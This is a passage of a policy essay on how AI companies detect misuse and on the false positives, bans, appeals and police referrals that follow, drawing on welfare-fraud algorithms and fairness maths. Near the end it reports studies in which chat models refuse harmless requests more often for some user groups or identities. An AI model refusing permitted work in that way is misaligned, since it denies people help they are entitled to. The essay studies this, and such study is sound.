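| Attacks caught, out of 168 | 75 | 126 |
| Harmless scenarios flagged, out of 168 | 3 | 6 |
| False positive rate | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| Precision in the test | 96.2% | 95.5% |
| Malicious users caught, out of 100 | 45 | 75 |
| Innocent users flagged, out of 999,900 | about 17,900 | about 35,700 |
| Precision among a million users | 0.2% | 0.2% |

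The calculation is easier with odds:

odds after a flag = odds before it × recall / false positive rate

A flag from the single-session detector multiplies the odds that a user is malicious by 25, and a flag from the inventory multiplies them by 21. If the odds start at 1 to 9,999, they end at about 1 to 400 with the detector and 1 to 480 with the inventory. Either flag would be strong evidence if half of all users were malicious. The inventory catches 30 more malicious people per million users than the detector, but for each additional one it catches, it wrongly flags nearly 600 more innocent people.

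The inventory would need a false positive rate of about one in 13,000, at the same recall, for even half of its flags to be right. A test with 168 harmless scenarios can't measure a rate that low. A company would have to run the detector on about 40,000 harmless users with no false flags to be 95% confident of it.

The true rates could be higher or lower. Some of the harmless scenarios were failed attacks, which probably look more suspicious than ordinary use, but real users have much longer histories in which to collect capabilities. The rate of one malicious user in 10,000 is also an assumption. A company can raise Magnet's threshold if it accepts lower recall.

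At a precision of 0.2%, acting on a flag is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 480 times as harmful as a wrongful action. That might be true if the action is to have another model read the account's history, but it would rarely be true of a ban.

Even when misuse could be catastrophic, a very low threshold, like the one behind Fable 5's safety margin, makes sense for refusals but not for bans. If missing a bioterrorist were a million times as bad as banning an innocent biologist, and the company could only ban or do nothing, it should ban anyone whose chance of being a bioterrorist is above one in a million. That could include most people who ask about dangerous viruses. But the company can usually prevent most of the same harm by withholding the answer, which hurts the biologist far less than a ban.

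More flags from the same detector may not help much. Three flags from the inventory would raise the odds of malicious intent to nearly even if they were independent. But a security trainer who writes fake phishing emails every week will trigger the same false alarm repeatedly, so the third flag adds almost nothing to the first. A company learns more from a different kind of evidence, such as a human review or the user's answer to a question.

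### From a warning to the police

| Response | Similar step in payments | What an honest user loses | How a malicious user gets around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Warning before a bank transfer | A moment's attention | Ignores it |
| Refusal or weaker model | Declining one payment but leaving the card active | One good answer | Rewords the request |
| Step-up check | One-time passcode | Time and some privacy | Finds a stand-in, or passes it honestly |
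| Suspension | Freezing a card until the customer answers | Access for some days | Uses another account |
| Ban | Closing the account | The service, and perhaps saved work | Uses another account |
| Police referral | Reporting a suspected crime | Privacy, and possibly a police visit | Moves to a model that nobody monitors |

The gentler responses also produce evidence. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of being malicious, and that 95% of honest users but only 40% of malicious ones pass a step-up check. The chance that this user is malicious rises to 57% if they fail and drops below 5% if they pass. The company can then decide with more confidence whether to suspend the account.

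An AI company's identity check reveals less than a bank's call to the cardholder. A passport and a selfie establish who the user is but not what they intend, since a criminal can have a valid passport.

A temporary suspension also ends by itself, so an honest person suspended by mistake gets the account back without complaining, while a mistaken ban lasts until someone notices it.

### OpenAI's cybersecurity checks

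OpenAI has used most of these steps for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders ask for nearly the same things, since it launched the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to the model's safety document, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached OpenAI's "High" level of hacking ability but added the safeguards as a precaution. In *Trusted Access for Cyber*, OpenAI acknowledged that developers and security professionals might be affected while it adjusted the classifiers.

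When Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, flagged a request as suspicious, it first passed the request to GPT-5.2, an older and weaker model. It told the user about the switch and accepted reports of mistakes through a feedback command (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*). With GPT-5.6, OpenAI may tell users that a request needs extra safety checks and offer a faster, less capable model in the meantime. Recent account activity partly determines whether users see this message.

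The next step is a temporary loss of access. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, its guide for businesses that build on its models, says it may cut off a customer whose suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. The restriction apparently lasts seven days, and a customer who needs access sooner can contact support. If the business gives OpenAI a separate identifier for each of its own users, OpenAI may cut off only the suspicious user, after human review and warnings. If it doesn't, the whole organisation may lose access, including users who did nothing to cause the flag.

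For customers whose data it has agreed not to keep, OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests, sometimes in the middle of a reply, presumably because nobody can read the history later.

Security professionals who keep running into these checks can apply for Trusted Access, which loosens them for approved users. In June 2026 OpenAI offered two levels beyond the default. The first had more precise safeguards for defensive work such as analysing malicious software. The second provided GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised model for people authorised to attack a system in order to test it. In August it reorganised the programme into two tiers, named Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that Blue provides GPT-5.6 Sol without the separate monitoring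 system's cybersecurity blocks, and that Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which can confirm that an attack on a software flaw works. It also reports that many defenders had been meeting high refusal rates from all the leading models.

Blue may not help defenders much with the most sensitive work. In a test described in it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*, the standard GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of the requests and the Blue version about 2%, while the older GPT-5.5-Cyber answered 57.3%. Removing the external checks made almost no difference, so the model's own training probably accounted for most of the refusals. A defender who needs these answers has to apply for Red, and OpenAI warns that neither identity verification nor Blue access guarantees admission.

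Applicants must tell OpenAI about their organisation and planned work, verify their identity and sign a binding agreement. Since 1 September they have also needed a hardware security key, a small device they must have with them to log in. OpenAI keeps monitoring users after approval and bans them from reselling access or using it in products for their own customers. For GPT-6 Cyber, the most capable model in the programme, customers must also list the network addresses that their requests will come from. These conditions address several problems that an identity check alone does not. Someone who steals a password can't log in without the hardware key, and someone who steals an API key would also need to use one of the listed addresses.

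In the cost rule, vetting lowers *p* before the detector runs. If it keeps out nine in ten malicious applicants and few honest ones, a flag that would have been right once in 400 times is right only once in 4,000. Wrongful refusals also do more harm in this group, because they interrupt security work. Both are reasons to set a higher threshold for vetted users. But a criminal who gets through can do more damage with a less restricted model.

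Vetting also can't show whether a particular target is legitimate. OpenAI lets approved users test only systems they own or have permission to test, and it asks businesses whose AI agents can take sensitive actions to check each action against the agreed scope. This leaves part of the judgement about intent to the customer, who may be the only one with a copy of the contract.

### What appeals can and can't measure

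Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many people appeal and how many appeals succeed. The series starts with *Platform Security* (2025). The percentages are calculated from its rounded figures.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
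| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods, but reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or reviewed appeals more generously. It may also have banned more people for reasons that are easy to disprove, such as appearing to be in an unsupported country. The early and late figures may cover different kinds of bans, because Anthropic's first two reports mentioned only breaches of its usage policy as grounds for a ban, and its report for late 2025 added its terms of service and regional rules.

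We can't infer how many innocent people were banned from the 42,000 reversals, because more than 96% of bans brought no appeal. Some of the people who didn't appeal were surely guilty or had another account ready, but others may have thought an appeal was hopeless and switched to ChatGPT. If every wrongly banned person appealed and won, 42,000 bans, or 0.4%, were mistakes. If the people who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did, and reviewers judged every appeal correctly, about 1.2 million bans were mistakes. The true number could be outside that range, since reviewers can reject an honest appeal or believe a dishonest one.

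Calculating the false positive rate from either figure also requires knowing how many innocent users Anthropic has. If there were 100 million innocent accounts, the two estimates would give rates of 0.04% and 1.2%.

A company could estimate the share of its bans that are mistaken much more accurately by having reviewers re-examine a random sample, including bans that nobody appealed. If they judged 50 out of 1,000 to be mistakes, the share for all bans would probably be between 4% and 6%, assuming the reviewers were right. This would take much less work than handling appeals. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in early 2026. If each took ten minutes, Anthropic would need 46 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week.

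Appeals are more useful as an early warning. A sudden rise in successful appeals against one rule suggests a problem with that rule, which the company can investigate before it has worked out any error rate. Someone other than the first reviewer should decide the appeal, because the first reviewer is likely to repeat the same mistake. Users who appeal also need to know roughly what they are accused of. If the company names the general rule, such as the one against phishing, a security trainer can send a contract or a letter from an employer as evidence, and the company avoids revealing to an attacker which words set off the classifier.

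### Wrongful bans at Discord and Google

The chat service Discord compares uploaded images with known harmful material. In 2026 its systems matched harmless pictures such as chessboards and inventories from the game Minecraft. False matches like this are normal, and Discord says a person always reviews them before it takes any action. Its system was supposed to pause the user's uploads during the review, but a bug banned the account immediately and then kept the ban from lifting automatically, according to Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug*.

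Discord's chief technology officer, quoted by GMX, said the bug had banned about 200 people over grid-like images and some 8,000 more since May over other images. Discord has since restored all the accounts. The detector may have been as accurate as usual, but for about two months the bug made each false match lead to the loss of an account instead of a short delay. A company that compared the actions its system took with the ones it was meant to take could have noticed thousands of unreviewed bans much sooner.

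At Google, the problem was how much one account controls. On 28 November 2026, Google disabled a developer's whole account while he was trying to complete an identity check for Antigravity, its AI coding app. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that millions of people saw his post about it. Google restored the account within a day and called the suspension "a mistake on our part". It blamed its protections against account hijacking, which it compared with a bank's fraud monitoring, and said the ban had nothing to do with his use of AI.

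Another developer said that a frozen Google payments account had also stopped his advertising income and his earnings from YouTube. A wrongful Google ban can take away someone's email, photos and way to reset other passwords, whereas a ban from Claude removes one tool. Google says that when people misuse its AI products, it normally warns them first and then disables only that product. That limit is sensible under the cost rule, because blocking the one service someone has abused prevents nearly all the harm that a wider ban would and does much less damage to a person wrongly accused.

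Google also plans to let more people recover suspended accounts with a code sent by text message. The developer got his account back quickly, but he had a viral post and a reply from someone at Google DeepMind. Sharma points out that most people have only the appeal form.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a teacher at a school before killing herself, according to Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, a report for the US broadcaster NPR. WFTV reported that 25 people were injured.

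OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Its abuse detection had identified the account in June 2025 for what the company called "furtherance of violent activities" (Associated Press, *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago*, 2026). OpenAI considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) but decided the activity did not meet its threshold. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that human reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning".

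The ban didn't keep her off ChatGPT, because she used a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it says it discovered this account only after her name became public. So the ban may have prevented very little, and it removed the one account that OpenAI knew to watch.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria, because someone planning violence may not mention a target, a method or a date to ChatGPT. Under the new criteria, the company would have referred the account. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. The premier of British Columbia called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

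Courts have not determined who at OpenAI made which decisions. Victims and their families allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended calling the police, but that the department responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the head of that department took part in the decision or that public relations influenced it. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, saying "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*).

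### Whether companies should tell the police more often

People who want more reporting argue that a company shouldn't be the only judge of a threat it has found. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the people who check these systems also profit from them, and that companies should have to report violent threats. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor quoted by paNOW, thinks the police should hear about serious concerns even when an attack isn't imminent, but not about every suspicion. In a survey by the Canadian news site The Logic, 77% of responding subscribers supported requiring companies to report suspected imminent violence, though nearly all had doubts about trusting the companies with their privacy.

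In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) argues against a lower threshold for reporting users to the police. Geist says it would encourage companies to watch their users more closely and could expose people to police investigations over private conversations. The same reasoning, Geist says, would also apply to email and text messages. Geist thinks the public should judge OpenAI by whether its process was reasonable and whether the company followed it, because people now view the case with hindsight.

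Unpublished's *Why Forcing AI Companies to Report Violent Threats Might Be a Mistake* adds that the police already knew about the attacker's mental health crises and the guns in her home, while OpenAI had only her chats. This weakens the claim that one call would have prevented the shooting. It could also support the opposite conclusion, because if OpenAI had reported her violent chats, officers who knew about the guns might have taken them much more seriously than OpenAI did. The article also objects that companies with a legal duty to report would protect themselves by reporting too much, and the police would struggle to find the real threats.

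An invented example shows how much that depends on what a company reports. Suppose 50 of 500 million users are preparing an attack, and a classifier flags 90% of them and 0.01% of everybody else. It flags 45 attackers and about 50,000 other people, far too many for the police to investigate properly. If trained reviewers then dismiss 99% of the false flags and keep 36 of the 45 real ones, the company refers 536 people, about 7% of whom are dangerous. By the cost rule, those referrals are worthwhile if a missed attack is more than about 14 times as bad as a wrongful referral. If the police could stop only one attack in ten, it would have to be more than about 140 times as bad.

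A mass shooting is surely worse than 140 discreet inquiries, although the comparison is closer if armed officers turn up at the door. The numbers therefore support referring cases that reviewers have read and still find alarming, and they count against a duty to pass on automated flags. The Tumbler Ridge account seems to have been a case that reviewers found alarming, since OpenAI's staff discussed referring it. But the public knows about that discussion only because a shooting followed. OpenAI has probably banned other users who produced violent content but never hurt anyone. Without knowing how many, nobody can tell how many harmless people the looser criteria will bring to police attention.

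AI companies already report child sexual exploitation in large numbers. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Anthropic made 15,079, and more than four-fifths of those came from matching uploaded files with known abuse images. Conversations can't be matched with a similar collection of known threats, because none exists, so reports about violence would rest much more on judgement.

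Geist would start by making companies publish their standards for contacting the police and the number of referrals they make each year. Canada's proposed Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, would do part of this by requiring chatbot services to be open about their reporting thresholds in a crisis, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*. When a user expresses an intention to hurt someone, the service would also have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to human help. A new regulator would issue guidelines on when to notify the RCMP, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, so the bill itself doesn't set how serious a threat has to be.

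## Finding out who bears the errors

An overall false positive rate can hide large differences between groups. If one user in nine writes in a language other than English, a detector that flags 1% of honest users could flag 0.5% of those who write in English and 5% of everyone else. Most of the evidence on such differences comes from welfare agencies, because journalists and campaigners have persuaded or forced several of them to open their records.

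### Details that stand in for intent

Detectors infer intent from details that correlate with it. Some of these details also correlate with a person's ethnicity, age or income, and researchers call them proxies.

Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch agency that pays student grants scored more than 350,000 students for the risk that they were claiming money they weren't entitled to. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes the simple hand-written rule the agency used, which was based on a student's type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents scored higher. The rule didn't mention ethnicity, but it singled out students with a non-European migration background, and nobody noticed for over ten years. In 2024 the education minister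 apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

An AI company's signals can have the same effect. Shared mobile networks and computers in libraries and internet cafés make strangers look connected. A new account is slightly suspicious in general, because banned users open new ones. But if the company began serving a country last month, every account there is new, and a model trained on worldwide data will add the same points to all their scores. Systems that look for unusual behaviour have a similar weakness. Denmark's benefits authorities use an algorithm called Really Single to predict whether claimants live alone. One of its inputs is "atypical" living patterns, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

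Occupation can also be a proxy. In the OpenAI user forum post *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, tanwe described losing a ChatGPT account after pasting in job candidates' résumés. The user recruits security professionals, so the résumés were full of phrases like "exploit development". Nobody has verified this story, and OpenAI moved the case to a private support ticket.

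### Why a detector can't pass every test of fairness

An AI company might have 10,000 users in each of two countries, 200 of them malicious in country A and 100 in country B. Suppose its classifier catches 80% of the malicious users and flags 1% of the honest ones in both countries. In A it would make 160 correct flags and 98 wrong ones, a precision of 62%. In B it would make 80 correct flags and 99 wrong ones, a precision of 45%. The company could adjust its thresholds or retrain the classifier to make the precision equal, but then the share of malicious users caught, the share of honest users flagged, or both would differ between the countries.

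| What the company makes equal | False positive rate in A and B | Precision in A and B | Recall in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate and recall | 1% and 1% | 62% and 45% | 80% and 80% |
| Precision and recall | 1% and 0.5% | 62% and 62% | 80% and 80% |
| False positive rate and precision | 1% and 1% | 45% and 45% | 40% and 80% |

If *b* is the base rate in a group, the definitions of these measures require that

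false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × *b* / (1 − *b*)

When *b* differs between two groups, at most two of the other three measures can be equal. The only exception is a detector that never flags an honest person, because its false positive rate is zero and its precision is 100% in both groups. The last row shows that a company can equalise precision and false positive rates, which people often describe as incompatible, but only by missing far more of the malicious users in country A.

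Whether to equalise false positive rates or precision across groups depends on what a flag leads to. If it leads straight to a penalty, equalising honest people's chance of being penalised seems most important. If a reviewer reads every case first, equal precision seems better, because the reviewer can then give a flag the same weight whichever group the user belongs to. The company also has to estimate how common malicious users are in each group, and its records will exaggerate the rate in any group it has watched more closely.

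### The Dutch welfare scandals

The best-known case of biased fraud detection is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model that the tax authority began using in 2013 to score applications by their risk of being inaccurate. The model gave higher scores to applicants who weren't Dutch citizens. The authority suspended the benefits of parents the model selected and asked them for more evidence, but often refused to say what was missing. The officials handling a case couldn't see what had produced its score. The authority also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of the operation, which gave it a reason to accuse people whether or not they had done anything wrong.

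The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Even a missing signature could leave a family owing a large sum, payable immediately, and some families lost their homes. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. It is unclear how much of this harm the model caused. Amnesty International attributes much of it to the authority's refusal to explain itself and to harsh rules, which made each error far more damaging than it needed to be.

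Rotterdam's welfare model is easier to judge because the city gave the model to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and accidentally included the training data. From 2017 to 2021, the city used the model to rank about 30,000 people on welfare and investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. Some investigations included home visits in which officials reportedly counted toothbrushes. The model had 315 inputs, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance and about 20 measures of language.

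To isolate the effect of one trait, the journalists made two copies of the data, changed only that trait, and scored both. The model flagged 2.2 times as many people when everyone was listed as speaking poor Dutch as when everyone was listed as fluent. It flagged 1.25 times as many when everyone was listed as a woman as when everyone was listed as a man. Combinations of traits had larger effects, and a migrant mother's profile was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man's.

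These figures show whom the model flagged, but the journalists couldn't calculate error rates by group because the city withheld the outcomes. They learned that the model was only 50% better than picking people at random. Age was its most important input, yet its training data included just 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. Rotterdam had written code to check whether some groups were over-represented among the people flagged, but never used it. The city suspended the model in 2021 after finding bias that it couldn't remove.

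### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. It used 15 inputs, none of them gender, nationality or ethnicity. The city tested the model for bias before using it, and the first version gave these results.

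| | Dutch applicants | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| All applicants who were wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |

The model looks harsher on Dutch applicants in the second row and harsher on everyone else in the other rows. Both results are possible because the base rates differed. The percentages imply that city staff labeled 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the others as deserving investigation, and the city admitted that these labels were subjective.

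The city decided to equalise the last row, so that each group would bear the same share of wrongful investigations. It retrained the model, giving less weight to applications that deserved investigation if they came from people with non-Western nationalities, and more if they came from Westerners. For applications that didn't deserve investigation, it did the reverse. In tests, this removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. It also widened the gap in how often flags were wrong, and made the model less fair to full-time parents, whom the city hadn't tried to protect.

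Then the city used the model on real applicants from June to August 2023, and the bias reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The city ended the pilot that November and later dropped the project, which had cost hundreds of thousands of euros, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

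Nobody has fully explained the reversal. The threshold was too low, which explains the extra investigations but not the change in who was wrongly flagged. The trial was also short, at three months. Still, the pilot shows that the results of a fairness test on old cases may not hold for new ones. The caseworkers were themselves more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and Dutch applicants than others. A company that replaces a biased model with human reviewers may therefore just change who bears the errors.

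### Evidence from the UK and from a bank

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to check requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main British welfare benefit. Staff review every request the model flags as high-risk, without seeing its score. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares groups over the year to March 2025. A figure of 2 in this table means the measured outcome occurred twice as often in that group as in the comparison group.

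| Group | Compared with | How often the model referred them | How often staff then refused payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The last column compares precision, because DWP counts a refusal as a correct referral. Referrals of non-UK nationals were about as precise as those of UK nationals, but the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, so the share of them who were checked unnecessarily was about 2.3 times as large. For people aged 55 to 65, the ratio must be above 2.8, because the model referred them more often and a larger share of those referrals were wrong.

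DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination, though it promised to retrain the model to reduce the differences by age and nationality. In *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain, accepted confidential evidence that nationality is not an input. So other inputs must account for the gap between nationalities. Some may be proxies for nationality, and some may reflect fraudsters who lie about who they are. DWP couldn't test for most other kinds of bias because too few claimants had answered its optional questions about things like ethnicity. Amnesty International, quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, complained that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". DWP is now testing another model,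 which would choose existing claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

Banks have released less than this, but one public dataset shows the same problem. In *Turning the Tables*, Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022) trained a generative model on a bank's records of online account applications to produce a million artificial applications with similar patterns. They trained 100 fraud detectors on the first six months of these applications and tested them on the last two, with each detector's threshold set to flag 5% of honest applicants.

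The most accurate detectors flagged honest applicants over 50 at more than three times the rate of honest younger ones. Since about 23% of applicants were over 50, the detectors wrongly flagged roughly 11% of the honest older applicants and 3% of the honest younger ones. Fraud was also more common among older applicants, at 1.8% compared with 0.9% for younger ones. Jesus and colleagues suggest that criminals prefer to impersonate older people because banks give older people more credit. If so, this impersonation makes honest older customers look suspicious.

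When the researchers made the fraud rates equal, many detectors became fairer. But when they made the older group's rate about five times the younger group's, they were surprised to find the detectors no less fair than before. The difference in fraud rates therefore explains only part of the gap.

### What is known about AI systems

The studies of AI measure how often a chat model refuses requests, whereas the welfare studies examined systems that flag people. Early work found that what users said about themselves could affect whether a model refused. Li and colleagues' *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) found that ChatGPT refused self-described fans of the Los Angeles Chargers, an American football team, more often than fans of the Philadelphia Eagles. The difference was 5% for requests for censored information and 10% for left-leaning political requests.

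Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, tested whether models respond differently when users state their identity than when their dialect implies it. They gave two open-weight models 2,219 prompts based on Wikipedia text about gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions the user said "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", or the same with "White" or "Singaporean". In others the user didn't mention race but wrote in African American English or Singaporean English. Refusals rose when the user claimed to be Black and fell almost to zero when the user wrote in dialect. Haq and Saldías think safety training has made the models react to explicit words about identity. They used only one short instruction in each dialect, which they wrote themselves, so the results may not apply to how people really write.

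The paper also cites research in which automated detectors of harmful content disproportionately flagged text in African American English. Those detectors are closer to what a misuse classifier does. Together, the results suggest that the same dialect could make a chat model more willing to help someone and a separate classifier more likely to flag them. A company that tested only one of the two would misjudge how it treats those users.

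Haq and Saldías also summarise an earlier study by Poole-Dayan and co-authors, which added short user biographies to multiple-choice questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 answered less accurately and withheld information more often when the user had less education, had weaker English or came from outside the United States.

Other studies examine the group a request mentions rather than the person who sends it. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that Llama-3-8B refused to respond to the sentence "Judaism is my heritage and my identity". After adjusting for the toxicity of the prompts about each group, it found gaps between groups of up to 1.16% for Llama-3-8B and 2.16% for Teuken. *VISTA* (2026) asked six models to describe people in photographs, and the size of the problem depended heavily on the model. Qwen2-VL refused to describe 51% of the Asian people and 35% of the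 Black people, while four of the models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group.

None of these studies shows how often a deployed misuse classifier wrongly flags honest people in different groups. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published its error rates by country, language or occupation, and Anthropic's figures on bans and appeals are totals. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) surveyed research on language models in fraud detection and content moderation and found little work on appeals or fair procedure. Gabani points out that publishing details of a live system can help the people it is meant to catch. That is a good reason to keep signals and thresholds secret, but a table of error rates by language would help an attacker very little.

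### The cost of proving innocence

A flag that leads only to an identity check can still deny access to honest people who can't pass the check. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1,000 honest people in each of two countries and asks them for a passport. If 95% have one in the first country and 60% in the second, 50 people lose access in the first and 400 in the second. Comparing false positive rates wouldn't reveal this difference, because the classifier was equally accurate in both countries.

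Failing the check is also weaker evidence of malicious intent in the second country. In the earlier example, where 95% of honest users passed the step-up check, a failure raised a user's chance of being malicious from 10% to 57%. If only 60% of honest users could pass, a failure would raise that chance to just 14%. A company that bans everyone who fails would make far more mistakes there.

Milli and colleagues studied this kind of cost in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019). In their model, an institution such as a lender knows that people will alter whatever it measures, so it raises its threshold to keep out those who don't deserve to pass. People who do deserve to pass then have to spend more time or money to get over it. Their average cost is the "social burden":

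social burden = average, over everyone who deserves to pass, of the cheapest change that gets them accepted

Suppose two honest people both score 5, but adding a point costs one of them £1 and the other £3. With a threshold of 6, they pay £1 and £3. If the institution raises the threshold to 8, they pay £3 and £9, so the gap between them grows from £2 to £6. Milli and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, an institution that becomes more accurate by raising its threshold increases the burden, most of all for the group that was already worse off.

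A subsidy meant to remedy this can backfire. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan showed in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2019) that if an institution pays part of one group's costs and then resets its threshold, both groups can end up worse off. Accepting several kinds of proof, such as a letter from an employer or a video call, is probably safer for an AI company than helping everyone get the same document.

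Documents don't help if nobody looks at them. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes Athenia Rodney, whose accounts Meta deleted over alleged child abuse material after hackers took them over. Rodney sent identity documents and contacted Meta staff on LinkedIn, but got the accounts back only after The New York Times intervened. Meta says its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and that older tools caused the bans the newspaper asked about. Even if the 13% figure is right, it is an average, so it doesn't show whether people without well-known supporters wait longer.

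A check can also be quick. When DWP's model flagged a request and staff then approved it, the payment was typically delayed by one day. That could still matter to someone with no money for food, but it is minor compared with what the Dutch parents suffered.

### The case for profiling

DWP defends its model partly by arguing that it spares honest people. The model finds fraud at 2.9 times the rate of a random sample, and DWP says it helped to more than halve the estimated scale of fraud on advances. If the model is accurate enough, even a group it treats worse than others can be better off than under random checks.

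Suppose that a random check finds fraud 10% of the time. To find 100 frauds, staff would have to check 1,000 people, 900 of them honest. A model 2.9 times as good would need only 345 checks, 245 of them on honest people. If a fifth of claimants are non-UK nationals and the model wrongly checks them 2.27 times as often as others, non-UK nationals would still face only about half as many wrongful checks as under random selection. With a model only 1.5 times as good as chance, like Rotterdam's, they would face about 14% more than under random selection, so the weaker model could not be defended on the grounds that it reduces wrongful checks for everyone.

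In May 2026 a Dutch state commission on discrimination called on the government to stop its current profiling. Sennay Ghebreab, who co-chaired the commission's inquiry, says in the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026) that nobody has convincingly shown profiling to be effective, and that research has found random sampling "just as effective, if not more effective". DWP's results contradict this for at least one model, but results from Rotterdam and Amsterdam partly support it.

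An AI company could not replace targeting with random checks, because misuse is much rarer than the rule-breaking found in Rotterdam. Random investigations there found a breach of the rules in about 21% of cases, including honest mistakes. If one AI user in 10,000 is malicious, a company would have to investigate 10,000 random accounts, on average, to find one malicious user. It would still need random checks to measure its errors.

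People harmed by misuse that screening misses also have a claim to fairness, and they usually didn't choose to use the product. Sometimes they belong to the same group as the people wrongly flagged. If criminals do prefer to impersonate older people, a bank that relaxed its checks on older applicants would avoid wrongly rejecting many of them but make it easier for criminals to steal other older people's identities.

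A company can reduce this conflict by relying more on what people do than on their location or account age. Those two signals might justify a quick extra check, but a ban needs evidence from the person's own requests.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

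Article 22 applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Counsel's *Good decision making*, an article on British welfare decisions, warns that people may dispute whether a process was solely automated. Courts have looked at what the human actually did. In 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam applied Article 22 to Uber's deactivation of drivers suspected of fraud, because the court considered the human involvement little more than symbolic. The article could also apply to an AI company whose reviewers approve almost every automated ban, if losing the account affects the user seriously enough. Such a serious effect seems more likely for a programmer who depends on the tool than for a casual user.

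The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to give reasons when they suspend an account for illegal content or a breach of their terms, and to say whether they used automation. Online platforms above a certain size must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months and have qualified staff supervise the decisions on them. But the Act defines an online platform as a service that spreads users' content to the public, as Facebook does, and a private conversation with a chatbot doesn't obviously fit that definition.

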